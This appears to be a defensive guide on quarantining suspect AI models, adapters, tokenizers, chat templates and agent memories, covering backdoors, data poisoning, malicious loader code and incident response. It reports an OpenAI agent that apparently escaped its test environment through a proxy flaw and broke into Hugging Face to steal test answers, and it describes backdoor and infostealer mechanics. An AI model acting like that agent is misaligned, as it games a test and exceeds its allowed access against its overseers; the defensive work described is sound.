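# Quarantining suspect AI models, agent memories and model files until their integrity is checked

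## What can be compromised, and what quarantine is for

Quarantining a file means moving it somewhere it can do no harm and keeping it there until someone has examined it. Antivirus programs have long done this with suspect programs and documents. Organisations that run AI models now need to do the same with a wider set of objects, because an AI system loads settings, scripts, a vocabulary and sometimes notes it wrote in an earlier session, as well as the model itself. An attacker who changes any of these can change what the system does, and several are plain text that anyone with access can edit.

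An artifact is any stored object that an AI system loads. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) divides artifacts into symbolic and trained ones. Scripts, templates and settings are symbolic, which means a competent reader can work out what they do by reading them. Nobody can do this with weights and adapters, which are trained, and this explains much of the difficulty of checking artifacts.

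### The parts that an AI system loads

The weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training produces and that determine how a model turns input into output. Someone who alters them changes the model's behaviour directly, and can do so in ways that ordinary use never reveals. A backdoor is behaviour planted in a model that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives a small example. A model is trained to answer questions about capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. In a fraction of the training examples, the attacker puts the phrase "Quartz ledger:" before the question and trains the model to agree with the user. Afterwards, if a user guesses that Quito is the capital of Peru, the model answers Lima, but it agrees on Quito if the phrase comes first. A working backdoor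 of this kind succeeds on nearly all triggered questions and leaves accuracy on the others unchanged at about 88%.

Guessing the trigger phrase is impractical. The model has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and "Quartz ledger:" takes four of them. There are about 6 × 10¹⁸ possible four-token sequences. The attacker also doesn't need to be involved in training. In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Tanveer (2026) planted triggered behaviour by editing a sparse selection of weights in finished models.

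An adapter is a small file of changes to a model's weights, which a user merges into a base model they already have. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that public hubs host hundreds of thousands of adapters of the common LoRA type, and that users often deploy one after little more than a quick sanity check. The study reliably planted backdoors in such adapters by poisoning their training data, so an adapter's small size doesn't make it safe. An adapter can also misbehave without an attacker if someone loads it onto a different version of the base model than the one it was trained on.

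The serialization format, which is how a model is written to disk, also matters because some formats can carry code that runs when a user loads the file. Python's pickle format, which the PyTorch framework uses, is one of them; SafeTensors, a weights-only format, prevents this by design. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, scanned 145,000 models uploaded to three public platforms in the spring of 2026 and found 41 malicious ones, all on Hugging Face, the largest of the three. One contained a reverse shell, which gives a remote attacker a command line on the victim's machine. It had been online for three days and downloaded 108 times. A weights-only format would have stopped that attack, but it doesn't protect against a backdoor in the weights themselves.

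Loader code reads the files and assembles the model. Some repositories include their own, and a user who runs it gives its author the same access that the user's own programs have. Configuration files mostly record sizes and settings, but they can also include a field that specifies where to fetch other files. Ding, Fu and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rusty Link in the AI Supply Chain* that an attacker who edits that field can send the user to a poisoned model in another repository.

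The tokenizer converts text into numbered tokens for the model, and converts the model's output back into text. NVIDIA's *Secure LLM Tokenizers to Maintain Application Integrity* gives an example of tampering with the input. If an attacker gives the word "deny" the number that belongs to "allow", an instruction to deny all unauthorised users reaches the model as an instruction to allow them. Output can be tampered with too. In *Tokenizer Tampering*, a write-up from the security firm HiddenLayer, Divyanshu (2026) edited one string, which turned a harmless command from the model into a destructive one by the time it reached the computer's shell. Fine-tuning does not rebuild the vocabulary, so models fine-tuned from the tampered one inherit the edit.

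A chat template is a small script, shipped with the model, that turns a conversation into the text the model receives. It runs on every request. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) added fewer than ten lines to the templates of eighteen models, without changing the weights. The altered templates inserted a hidden instruction before everything else whenever the user's message contained a chosen phrase. Factual accuracy fell from 90% to 15% on average when the phrase was present, and they measured no loss when it was absent.

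Datasets can also be compromised, though they cause harm less directly, through the next model trained on them. In *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, the Australian government and seven partner agencies, including New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), advise organisations to keep outside data on dedicated, isolated systems and test it before letting it in.

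Memory entries fit the pattern least well. A memory entry is a stored fact, summary, instruction or past action that an AI agent (a model that uses tools to carry out tasks) can retrieve in later sessions. It usually has no publisher and no approved original to compare it with. The agent writes entries as it works, sometimes from web pages or emails that strangers wrote. If an entry gives the wrong bank details for a supplier, the agent may retrieve it weeks later and pay the wrong account, even though its weights and code are sound.

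### How quarantine differs from deletion, rollback and blocking

Quarantining an artifact means making it unavailable for normal use while preserving it until someone decides what to do with it. The definition in the National Security Archive's *Cyber Glossary*, which comes from the US standards agency NIST, is narrower and covers only files that contain malware. It assumes the file has already been found malicious, which is usually not yet the case with a suspect model. The US cybersecurity agency CISA's playbook entry *Quarantine Suspicious Files* (2025) uses the wider sense. In its procedure, defenders move the file to a location with strict permissions, log its source and why it was flagged, analyse it, and only then delete or release it.

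Deletion destroys the object. Rollback restores an earlier version, which gets the system running again but doesn't show whether the replaced version was compromised, and it helps only if the earlier version was sound. Blocking stops a particular use, such as a download or a network connection, but leaves the object in place, so it may still be reachable another way. An operator will often want to combine these measures, for example by quarantining the suspect weights, blocking the repository that supplied them, and restoring last month's version.

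PyPI, the public repository for Python packages, shows why it is useful to have an option between doing nothing and deleting. Its administrators used to respond to reported malware mainly by removing the whole project, which they could rarely reverse. PyPI (2026) reports 700 to 800 new projects a day, and in 2024 PyPI had one full-time security employee, so malware could stay installable while people decided what to do. PyPI's *Project Quarantine* (2024) describes the remedy. A quarantined project stays in the database, but nobody can install it and its owner cannot modify it. An administrator can lift the quarantine at any time. PyPI already had a weaker measure, the "yank", but installers can still fetch a yanked release.

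PyPI quarantined the AI library LiteLLM in March 2026 after attackers published two versions that stole credentials. Later updates to FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) record the withdrawal of both versions and the end of the quarantine. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) then listed the releases that its maintainers had audited, each with its hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file's bytes and that changes if any byte changes. Removing the whole project would also have removed the sound releases.

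### Why the suspect object has to survive

Quarantine preserves the suspect object as evidence. An examiner can find out what it did and use its hash to look for other copies, and CISA recommends further analysis of confirmed malware so that defenders can adjust their detection. An organisation that deletes its only copy of a trained model also cannot rebuild it the way it could recompile a program, because, as Cesarano and Monperrus explain, two runs of the same training procedure on the same hardware produce different weights.

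The suspicion may also be wrong, and how often depends heavily on what raised it. Ding and colleagues analyzed 1,000 repositories that simple rules had flagged for suspicious configuration files and cleared 998 of them. Ali and Case cite an earlier method that flagged models for suspicious system activity while they loaded, and 84% of its flags were false alarms. Human reports to PyPI were much more accurate. Of about 140 projects that administrators quarantined in the feature's first months, only one was released, after its owner fixed a violation of the rules on obfuscated code.

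Much of this is because malicious models are rare. One tool caught 41 among 145,000 models, or about one in 3,500, though it may have missed some. A check that wrongly flagged just 1% of the good models in that collection would flag about 1,450 of them, along with at most the 41 known bad ones. An operator who deleted every flagged model would destroy about 35 good models for every bad one. Holding the flagged models instead takes up storage and causes delays, but the operator can recover from both.

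### Four questions about a suspect artifact

What an examiner wants to know about an artifact in quarantine comes down to four questions:

1. **Bytes:** are these the bytes that someone approved?
2. **Origin:** who made them, and how?
3. **Hidden content:** do they contain code or instructions that should not be there?
4. **Behaviour:** does the model behave as its producer claims?

A hash can show whether a file's bytes have changed, provided the examiner has a trustworthy hash to compare it with. A signature can supply one, because it is cryptographic proof that the holder of a certain key or identity approved exactly these bytes. Since a model usually consists of many files, *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends a single signature over a manifest that lists every file with its hash. The examiner recomputes every hash,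 so a swapped tokenizer shows up as a mismatch even when the weights are intact. A mismatch doesn't prove malice, since a broken download or converting a model to a more compact form also changes the bytes.

Producers can also sign claims about a model's origin and behaviour, such as which process and inputs produced it or what it scored on a benchmark. The signature reveals any later change to the claim, but the examiner still has only the producer's word that the claim is true. CoSAI itself warns that signing does not guarantee performance or robustness. To find hidden content, someone has to open and inspect the files or run them under observation.

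A model can have a valid signature and still be compromised, for example if its training data was poisoned before it was signed. An attacker could do this by planting documents on web pages that a laboratory collects for training. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested such an attack in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, mixing the documents into the training data themselves. Each document contained a trigger followed by gibberish. The trained models wrote normally until the trigger appeared and then produced gibberish. At all four model sizes tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, 250 documents were enough to cause this, while 100 were not. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 260 billion training tokens.

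The laboratory suspects nothing, so it signs the model and publishes it. A customer's checks then confirm that the bytes are the ones the laboratory approved, that the origin is as stated, and that there is no hidden code, assuming a weights-only format and clean scripts. But the model has a backdoor, which the customer's benchmark will not reveal unless it happens to include the trigger. The checks all worked, but a signature protects a file only from the moment of signing, and the damage came earlier. New Zealand's agency and its partners make the same point about data in their guidance: hashes and signatures verify data only against the source, and do not cover changes made before publication. Gibberish is a mild harm, which Souly and colleagues chose because they could measure it during training. They also poisoned the fine-tuning of a model so that a trigger made it comply with harmful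 requests it would otherwise refuse, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data.

A model with a tampered chat template will also pass a behaviour test that lacks the trigger phrase, but comparing the template with the original exposes the change at once. This comparison requires an original, which can be hard to obtain. Fogel and colleagues note that volunteers, rather than the original developers, produce many of the compact files that people run, and that no independent check exists for the templates inside them.

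### The order of the work

The process goes from suspicion to isolation, checking, a decision, and a recheck. Isolation has to come before checking because some checks run the suspect item. Just loading a malicious pickle file can execute its payload, and all the trigger-recovery methods Khilar surveys run the suspect model.

The checks may well be inconclusive, particularly when the concern is a backdoor. If analysis cannot determine whether a file is safe, CISA advises weighing the risk of deleting it against the risk of releasing it, and then choosing. Anyone who releases an artifact should check it again at the point of use, because it can change after the first check. NVIDIA warns that an attacker who can write to the folder where a computer caches downloaded models can edit the tokenizer there after the download and before the program loads it. CoSAI therefore recommends verifying a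 model's signature immediately after download and, ideally, again just before loading the model from disk into memory.

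## Deciding what to quarantine and finding every copy

An operator can quarantine every artifact that arrives from outside, or only those that look suspicious. The second approach takes less work because most artifacts go straight into use, but it relies on detecting problems in time.

Malicious models often go undetected. Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025) describes two models whose uploader had packed them in an unusual archive type and put a deliberate error in the pickle data after the malicious code. Hugging Face's scanner reported the error but missed the dangerous functions before it. Judging by screenshots, both models stayed online unnoticed for more than eight months. The scanners also failed to catch the model with a reverse shell that Ali and Case found. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (halaali198, 2026)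 reports that each scanner had either returned "No issue" or was still queued. Holding every download until its scans finish would have fixed the problem of queued scans, but not the wrong results.

Popularity is a poor reason to exempt a repository from quarantine, because it is easy to fake. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* describes a November 2026 malware campaign in which the attackers' accounts gave each other about 340,000 GitHub stars, roughly 200 per repository.

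Quarantining everything delays every download, and because malicious files are rare, examiners spend most of their time on sound ones. Recording the hash of each version released from quarantine reduces the delay and the work, since identical files don't need to be examined again. Quarantining everything is the safer default for artifacts from outside, but it can't be the whole policy, because an artifact that passed on arrival may come under suspicion months later, when it is already in use.

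### Grounds for suspicion

Some grounds justify much more disruption than others, and most have possible innocent explanations.

| Ground | Possible innocent explanation | What it justifies at once |
|---|---|---|
| The hash does not match the approved one | A broken download, or conversion to another format | Refuse to load the file, keep it, and fetch a fresh copy to compare. If the file changed after approval, find out who could write to that storage |
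| The signer is unknown | The publisher has a new key | Hold the file on arrival and ask the publisher through a separate channel. An older version with a good signature can keep running |
| A security advisory names the artifact | The advisory covers other versions only | Stop new loads, search for every copy, and find out which machines ran it |
| Someone has breached the supplier's account | The intruder did not touch the artifacts | Replace any tokens the supplier holds, pause new downloads, and recheck what arrived since the breach began |
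| The model's behaviour has changed without explanation | A new prompt, setting or data source, or chance | Save the inputs and outputs, restrict access if the change is harmful, and compare the hash of every part |

A security breach at a supplier may call for less than full quarantine, as one at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows. An OpenAI agent, apparently trying to steal the answers to a test it was taking, got in through a malicious dataset that ran code on a processing machine. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported access to some internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no evidence of tampering with public models and verified that its container images and published packages were clean. It advised users to replace their access tokens and review recent activity on their accounts.

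That was reason enough for a customer to change tokens the same day, but hardly reason to take every model from Hugging Face out of service. The company's later reconstruction, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), dates the recovered attacker actions to between 9 and 13 July. Customers can use dates like these to choose which downloads to recheck first.

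A change in behaviour may be the most urgent reason to quarantine, because it may already be harming users, but it reveals little about which artifact to quarantine. Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems* points out that bad behaviour can come from the interaction of training data, fine-tuning, retrieved documents and the user's own context, and that an investigation may never isolate a single defect. Comparing hashes is an easy first step. If the weights, tokenizer and template all match the approved manifest, the cause is more likely to be in the data the model received, or to have already been in the model when someone approved it.

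### The first hour for a model in service

The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) adapts the usual procedure for security incidents to AI systems. Before any incident, its workflow has the organisation list its production models and their owners, back up models and their document indexes, and practise restoring them. When something looks wrong, responders confirm that it is a security incident, work out which components it affects, and set a priority. They then contain the problem, remove its cause and restore the service in stages, with extra monitoring. A review follows within one to two weeks of resolution.

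The framework also specifies in advance who may act. In its sample division of roles, an AI engineer takes the model offline and the incident commander is accountable for the decision. Lawyers are only consulted, so they can't delay the decision.

Hugging Face advises other defenders to have a vetted open-weight model ready to run on their own machines. Its responders wanted to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 logged attacker actions, but the commercial models they tried first refused because their safety filters couldn't distinguish the responders from attackers. An open-weight model on the company's own machines did the work in hours rather than days. The Coalition for Secure AI warns that attackers may also target AI analysis tools, and suggests running the tools in an isolated environment.

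Sources seem to disagree about what to do first. The Coalition for Secure AI wants responders to make forensic copies before containment, including copies of the model's weights and the state of its vector database, the index an AI system uses to look up documents. It also wants them to keep the prompts, settings and raw outputs, because a model will generally not produce exactly the same output if given the same input again. Microsoft puts containment before investigation and wants at least one containment action to be possible within 60 minutes of declaring an incident, without waiting for a root cause.

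An operator can usually do both, since copying files is much quicker than investigating them. A model with 70 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in about two minutes. If the model is sending out private data or making payments, even two minutes is too long, and the operator should cut its connections first. This leaves the files and the running process intact for copying, whereas restarting the machine would erase its working memory, which may hold the only trace of an attack.

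The next step is to stop machines from loading the suspect files. Many services automatically start extra copies of a model when traffic rises, and each new copy reads those files. The operator therefore has to block the files at the place machines fetch them from, and also stop the copies already running.

Users still need a service, so the operator switches to a known good version. The Coalition for Secure AI calls this a hot swap to a safe snapshot. The swap should replace the tokenizer, chat template, configuration and adapters along with the weights, since someone could have changed any of them. The snapshot must also date from before the tampering, which is hard to confirm in the first hour. An operator who doesn't know when the tampering began may do better with a different model from a different supplier.

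Finally, the operator revokes every credential that the model or its host could reach, such as keys for other services, cloud tokens and database passwords. Whoever issued a credential can revoke it without waiting for the holder to ask. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face after the July breach to have credentials revoked and learned that they had already been revoked. OpenAI also learned from that exchange that it was responsible for the attack.

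Microsoft plans two longer stages after this one. Responders spend the first 24 hours extending the block to variants of the problem, and the following days or weeks fixing it at the source. Each stage ends with a watch period, because one successful test is weak evidence when a system's outputs vary.

### Containment for different kinds of system

What else responders should do depends on how the system is built. The Coalition for Secure AI lists different containment steps for each design:

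- For a plain language model, responders check inputs more strictly, filter outputs and lower the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is.
- For a model with memory, they reset the memory, isolate sessions from each other and purge the conversation history.
- For a model that retrieves documents, they quarantine the data source and validate what the model retrieves.
- For an agent, they disable its tools, tighten authorisation and check that it has no more access than it needs.

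An agent that also retrieves documents needs the last two sets of steps together, with particular attention to the interfaces between its parts.

The steps for a plain model suit an attack that arrives in a user's message. They do little against a backdoor in the weights, because a lower temperature doesn't remove the trained behaviour and an input filter can't block a trigger phrase that nobody knows. If the weights are suspect, taking them out of service is the only adequate response.

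Responders have to copy a model's memory before resetting it, or they will destroy the entry they need to examine. Under the framework's separate playbooks for poisoned memory, they suspend access to the suspect part and keep a snapshot for analysts. If the model retrieves documents, replacing it may change nothing, since the replacement will read the same poisoned documents. An agent's tools are the most urgent to cut off, because they can turn a bad output into a payment or a deleted file.

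### When the machine is suspect too

If an artifact has already run code, the operator has to deal with the machine it ran on as well as the files. One example is a malicious imitation of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model, which someone uploaded to Hugging Face as "Open-OSS/privacy-filter". The security firm HiddenLayer identified it on 7 May 2026 (*Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"*, 2026), and Hugging Face removed it.

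The imitation's description was almost identical to OpenAI's. The important difference was an instruction to run `start.bat` on Windows or `loader.py` on other systems. The loader printed fake training output, then called a function whose name suggested that it checked the files for changes. The function instead switched off a security check for web connections, fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and passed it to Windows to run in a hidden window.

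That command downloaded a script, which requested administrator rights and set Microsoft's antivirus software to ignore the file it was about to install. The script then ran that file with the highest system privileges. The file was an infostealer, a program that collects secrets and sends them to an attacker. It took browser passwords, session cookies, cryptocurrency wallets and login details for remote servers. On Linux and macOS the hidden command failed.

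HiddenLayer advised anyone who had run a file from the repository on Windows to treat the whole system as compromised and to wipe and reinstall it rather than try to clean it. The owner should not log in to anything from the machine before wiping it, and should replace every credential stored there once the machine is isolated. This includes browser sessions, because a stolen session cookie can let an attacker in without a password or second login step.

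Deleting the repository would not have been enough. The command came from an outside site, so the attacker could change what it did without touching the repository, and a later examination of the files might not reveal what had run on a particular day. The malware also tried to disable two Windows features that help security software detect it, which makes the machine's own records unreliable. The scheduled task that launched the infostealer deleted itself within seconds, so an owner who looked for it a week later might find nothing, even though the passwords had been stolen.

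Someone who downloaded the repository and never ran anything from it only has files to quarantine. But loading a model can run code from its repository. In November 2026, an attacker's AI agent published a fake Llama model whose configuration file pointed to malicious Python code. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), anyone who loaded the model with remote code allowed would have run a credential stealer before the program read any weights.

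Other malicious models do nothing when loaded. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) describes two from an account called Mir2k, each with a Windows program hidden after the weights. An altered chat template made the model begin every answer with a command, and the hidden program ran only if the user pasted that command into Windows. ThreatRoundup advises people who downloaded these models to look for two traces and treat the computer as compromised if either is present. This test is reasonable for malware known to leave traces, but it would be a poor one for the fake Privacy Filter, where it is safer to wipe any Windows machine that ran the code.

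The number of machines affected is unknown. The fake repository showed about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours, but HiddenLayer considers both figures almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked it, 657 had names that fit one of two patterns typical of automatic generation. An organisation can learn more about whether it was affected by searching its own network logs for connections to the attacker's addresses.

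### Why names and hashes miss copies

After an operator quarantines one copy of an artifact, other copies may still be in use. Searching for them by name is unreliable, because a name can refer to different files at different times and the same files can have several names. The two Mir2k models had clean templates when they first appeared, and the attacker replaced both templates on 26 November. A copy downloaded before that date contains the hidden program without the instruction that launches it, but has the same name as the later version. ThreatRoundup lists three byte-identical models from another account under three names, with a further copy on Ollama, a separate service for running models locally.

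Searching by hash finds byte-identical copies under any name, but misses copies with even a small change. Two weeks before the fake Privacy Filter came to light, another account had uploaded six repositories with almost the same loader. The two versions of `loader.py` have different hashes, so a search for one would have missed the other. HiddenLayer connected them because both fetched commands from the same web address, and because suspicious accounts that had liked the fake Privacy Filter followed the other uploader.

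Models derived from a suspect one are even harder to find, because routine changes give the file a new hash. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights, merging combines the weights of two or more models, and quantization stores weights less precisely to save space. The resulting model can still have the original's problem.

| Kind of copy | Does the original file's hash still match? | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
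| Fine-tuned model | No | Training records, and the base model named in its description |
| Merged model | No | The merge settings, which list the parent models |
| Adapter trained on the suspect model | No | The adapter's configuration, which normally names its base model |
| Quantized version | No | Conversion records and the model's description |
| Container image (a packaged application with its files) | Yes, for an unchanged file inside it, but not for the whole image | Unpack the image and hash the files |
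| Cached download | Yes | Hash the files on every machine that could have loaded the model |

An adapter trained on a suspect model doesn't contain that model's weights, but loading the adapter usually means loading those weights too. If the adapter itself is suspect, the operator should look for models it has been merged into, since these have no separate adapter file. Quantized versions should be checked separately even if the original passes, because an attacker can build a model that behaves normally at full precision and misbehaves only after quantization.

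The search should also include the parent of a suspect fine-tune, since the fine-tune may have inherited its problem. The search is much easier if an organisation records the parent's hash whenever it trains, merges or converts a model, because it can then look up the descendants in a list. Without such records, finding them depends on labels that other people chose to write.

### How far flagged models spread

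Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, measured how widely copies of flagged models and references to them spread in public. They started with 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security database had flagged as of January 2026, mostly for risks such as code that runs when the model loads. They searched GitHub for each model's exact name and used Hugging Face's records to find derived models and hosted applications.

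GitHub repositories still referred to 3,757 of the flagged models, or 22%, in 21,313 places across 5,040 repositories. Some of those repositories also produced a total of 185 software packages, mostly container images, so a flagged model may reach people who have never seen its page. On Hugging Face, 136 of the flagged models had a total of 419 fine-tuned derivatives, and the database had flagged only 43 of those derivatives.

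One flagged model, a text sentiment classifier, had 24 fine-tuned derivatives. Most of them had never been scanned, so the lack of a flag on a derivative is weak evidence that it is safe. Only four had moved to the SafeTensors format.

Nguyen and colleagues also examined how developers load flagged models in 1,156 non-test Python files from 817 repositories. They converted each file into a graph of how its parts connect, then used a program to find the structures that recurred most often around a flagged model's name. None of the recurring patterns included a hash or provenance check. Any conditions before loading were for things such as choosing which model to use or checking whether a saved copy already existed. They also found 553 places where the way the code loaded a model could expose it to the model's reported weakness. In 261 of these, the developer had left out or switched off an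 available safeguard against malicious pickle files.

These figures measure exposure and do not show that anyone was harmed. A program may refer to a model without ever loading it, and a flagged model may not be malicious. The most frequently referenced model, with 976 mentions, is one that Hugging Face made for testing software. Because the method looks for common patterns, it could also miss a few projects that do check.

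The count is probably too low in other respects. A search for exact names misses any program that assembles the name from pieces or reads it from a settings file elsewhere, and derived models appear only if their makers declared the parent. An operator who has just quarantined a model should search code and container images as well as storage, because a program that still contains the model's name may download it again the next time it starts.

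## Building a holding area for suspect files

Once an operator has found a suspect file and its copies, they need a holding area that preserves each file exactly as it arrived and lets people examine it without exposing anything it could damage or steal. The holding area can also take in new downloads, which need the same treatment before anyone uses them.

### Storage, accounts and machines

When a file arrives, a program should compute its hash and store the file under that hash instead of the publisher's filename. A changed file has a different hash, so a new version cannot silently replace an old one. Anyone who opens the file later can recompute the hash and check that the contents still match. For a model made of many files, the operator also stores the manifest under its own hash, which identifies the complete set.

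Write-once storage adds a lock that prevents anyone, including an intruder who wants to remove evidence, from overwriting or deleting the file for a set period. According to AWS's *Supportability of Amazon S3 features*, the malware scanner for S3, Amazon's cloud storage service, can still read locked files. AWS also suggests that customers can have malicious files deleted automatically after a scan, but the operator of a holding area should leave this option off.

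The holding area should have its own cloud account and its own administrators, so that an intruder who steals a production administrator's password can't release or erase quarantined files. Code that escapes from a quarantined file also ends up in an account with little worth stealing, if no machine there stores production credentials.

The machines that examine files should have no route to the internet. The fake Privacy Filter had to fetch its harmful part from outside, and an infostealer achieves little if it can't send data to its owner. The examiners' tools still need updates, however. Google Cloud's *Deploy automated malware scanning for files uploaded to Cloud Storage* describes a setup in which a separate process keeps a local copy of the scanner's malware database, so the scanner doesn't need to fetch updates from the public internet.

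An agent can escape through an exception of this kind. The OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 started in a test environment without direct internet access. The environment had a package proxy, a server that fetches software libraries on behalf of machines that can't, and the agent escaped through a previously unknown flaw in it. JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026), from the company that makes the proxy software, adds that agents used an upload credential someone had left behind to keep a shared memory. Machines in a holding area should therefore be able to read from a proxy but never write to it, and the operator should patch the proxy as urgently as any server that faces the internet.

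Some checks involve running the suspect model or its code. For these, the operator starts a fresh virtual machine (a computer simulated in software), gives it a read-only copy of one artifact, collects the results and destroys the machine so that nothing the artifact did there can affect the next examination. This makes the checks slower, because each new machine needs its own copy of what may be a very large model.

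### The states of an artifact

A workable scheme has five states, with a rule for who or what may move an artifact out of each.

| State | What it means | Who or what may move the artifact on |
|---|---|---|
| Received | The intake program has stored the artifact and recorded its hash, source and arrival time | The intake program, to "held" |
| Held | Nobody can load the artifact | An examiner or a scheduling program, to "under examination" |
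| Under examination | An isolated machine has a read-only copy | The scheduling program, back to "held" if a check does not finish. An approver, to "released" or "rejected" |
| Released | Production machines can load these exact bytes | Any member of the security team, back to "held" |
| Rejected | Nobody can load the artifact, but the locked copy remains | An approver, back to "held" if new evidence appears |

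Someone other than the person who asked for the model should approve its release. Any one person can put an artifact back into quarantine, because a mistaken release can do much more harm than the delay a mistaken hold usually causes.

Cloud providers enforce states like these in two main ways. Google Cloud's design has separate stores for unscanned, clean and quarantined files, and a scanning service moves each file to the right one. AWS leaves the file where it is and attaches a label. AWS's *Using tag-based access control (TBAC) with Malware Protection for S3* gives a policy with two rules. The first blocks everyone except the scanner from reading a file unless it is labelled "no threats found". The second stops everyone except the scanner from setting that label, since otherwise anyone who could edit labels could release a file. AWS warns that some users with access may still be able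 to override the label, and tells larger organisations to add a rule across all their accounts.

Labels avoid copying very large files, but a single mistake in the policy exposes every quarantined file. Separate stores are safer for suspect models, especially if the production account has no permission to read the quarantine store. Under either design, a clean malware scan shouldn't trigger release by itself, because a malware scanner can't detect a backdoor in the weights. The operator should change the label or move the file only after all the required checks have finished.

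An Australian government control, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *ISM-1778*, requires a person to review any data that fails a security check when it is manually imported to a system. The data stays in quarantine until the reviewer approves or refuses its release. The control does not cover files that are still waiting to be scanned.

### When a check does not finish

When a scanner crashes, times out or can't read a file, a system that fails open lets the file through, while one that fails closed keeps it blocked.

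AWS lists five possible scan results: a threat was found, no threats were found, the file was too large for the scanner, the scanner had no permission to read the file, or the scan failed. The AWS policy unlocks a file only if the result is "no threats found", so files that couldn't be scanned stay blocked. A file with no scan label also stays blocked, and the reason can be trivial. S3 allows ten labels per file by default, and if all ten are in use, the scanner can't add its own.

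The size limit is a particular problem for AI models, because their weight files are often among the largest an organisation stores. Under a strict policy, a file too large to scan would stay blocked for good, even if it was sound. Users who need the model will then look for a way around the holding area. Microsoft described this pressure when it introduced quarantine for container images. Deployments had to stall or fail while a scan ran, and some customers deployed the unscanned image instead. Microsoft's *Use container image quarantine pattern* describes an option that prevents anyone from fetching a newly uploaded image until a security tool has marked it as passed.

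Failing closed is the better default for new artifacts, as long as someone gets an alert about each unfinished check and has another way to complete it. For an oversized weight file, that could be a tool that reads it in pieces. If no such tool exists, a named person can accept the risk in writing, for one file hash and a limited time.

Artifacts already in service need a different rule. If a scanner breaks down, blocking every model due for a routine rescan would cause an outage without any evidence of an attack. The operator can let machines keep loading artifacts whose hashes have already been released, and hold only new ones until the scanner works again. Disabling the scanner then doesn't help an attacker get a new file released.

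### One registry or a check on every machine

An operator can send every download through one central registry, or install a check on each machine that loads models. With a registry, the operator has one policy to maintain and one place to block a bad artifact. The registry's log also records which machines downloaded each file, identified by its hash, so the operator can find copies much faster. JFrog, which sells such a registry, says developers' daily work stays the same once their tools point to it.

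The registry works only if machines can't bypass it. A developer's laptop that can still reach Hugging Face directly will eventually load something nobody has examined, so the operator has to block direct downloads at the network. The registry also becomes a valuable target. The agent in OpenAI's test environment got out through a flawed proxy in Artifactory, the JFrog registry software that was meant to control what came in.

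Checks on each machine would still work if the registry were lost, and they can detect a file that changed after the download. But someone has to install them on every machine and keep them up to date, and a bad model can get in through a single forgotten server. Leaving these checks to individual programs has not worked well so far. Nguyen and colleagues found no hash or provenance check in any of the recurring patterns around flagged models.

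The two approaches combine well if the registry decides which files to release and each machine only compares a file's hash with the released one before loading it. That comparison also guards against changes made between the integrity check and the load. An intruder who controls the registry could still replace both the file and the hash, so the list of released hashes should be signed with a key that the registry doesn't hold.

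### Pinning an exact version

An examiner approves the exact files they checked, but most programs request a model by name. On Hugging Face, a request that gives only the repository's name normally gets the newest version. Suppose an operator had examined the two Mir2k models while their chat templates were still clean, and had approved them by name. The next download would have included the altered templates, and users would have trusted them because of the earlier approval.

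Pinning means specifying one exact version. Hugging Face gives every change to a repository its own identifier, which a program can use to download the files as they were after that change. A version label such as "v2" or "latest" is not a pin, because the publisher can usually attach it to different files later. In the operator's own registry, the pin should be the manifest's hash, which depends only on the files.

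A pin has to cover everything the model loads. If a configuration file points to code in a second repository, pinning the first repository doesn't stop the code in the second from changing. An adapter and its base model each need a pin. Operators should also load from their own stored copy, since a publisher can delete the pinned version or the whole repository.

The drawback is that fixes no longer arrive automatically, so someone has to follow the publisher's security notices and send each new version through the holding area. This is still better than letting the publisher, or anyone who takes over the publisher's account, change a production system without approval.

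### Waiting periods for new uploads

Some operators may prefer to hold every new upload for a fixed time, such as a week, even if it passes all checks, so that other people have time to discover any problem. A week's wait could have protected people who downloaded the reverse-shell model in its first three days online, if they had learned of the malware before the week ended. It would not have helped with the two models that stayed on Hugging Face unnoticed for more than eight months. A wait also depends on somebody else examining the file early, so it gives little protection when hardly anyone uses the model.

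Each version's waiting period has to start when the publisher uploads that version. If it starts when the repository first appears, an attacker can publish a harmless model, wait a week and then replace it with a malicious one.

A waiting period for new releases also delays security fixes. According to JFrog, OpenAI was running a fully patched version of Artifactory less than two days after the first security event. A seven-day wait from the fix's release would have left the flaw open for at least five more days, in software that agents had already used to escape. A waiting period would similarly delay a fix for loader code or a tampered tokenizer.

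An operator can let an approver waive the wait for an urgent fix. The waiver should cover only the wait, not the other checks, since an attacker can also describe a malicious version as an urgent fix. Waiting some days for a new model version does little harm, because new versions usually improve performance and only occasionally close a security hole. The wait is much harder to justify for the software that loads and serves models.

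### What eight national agencies ask for

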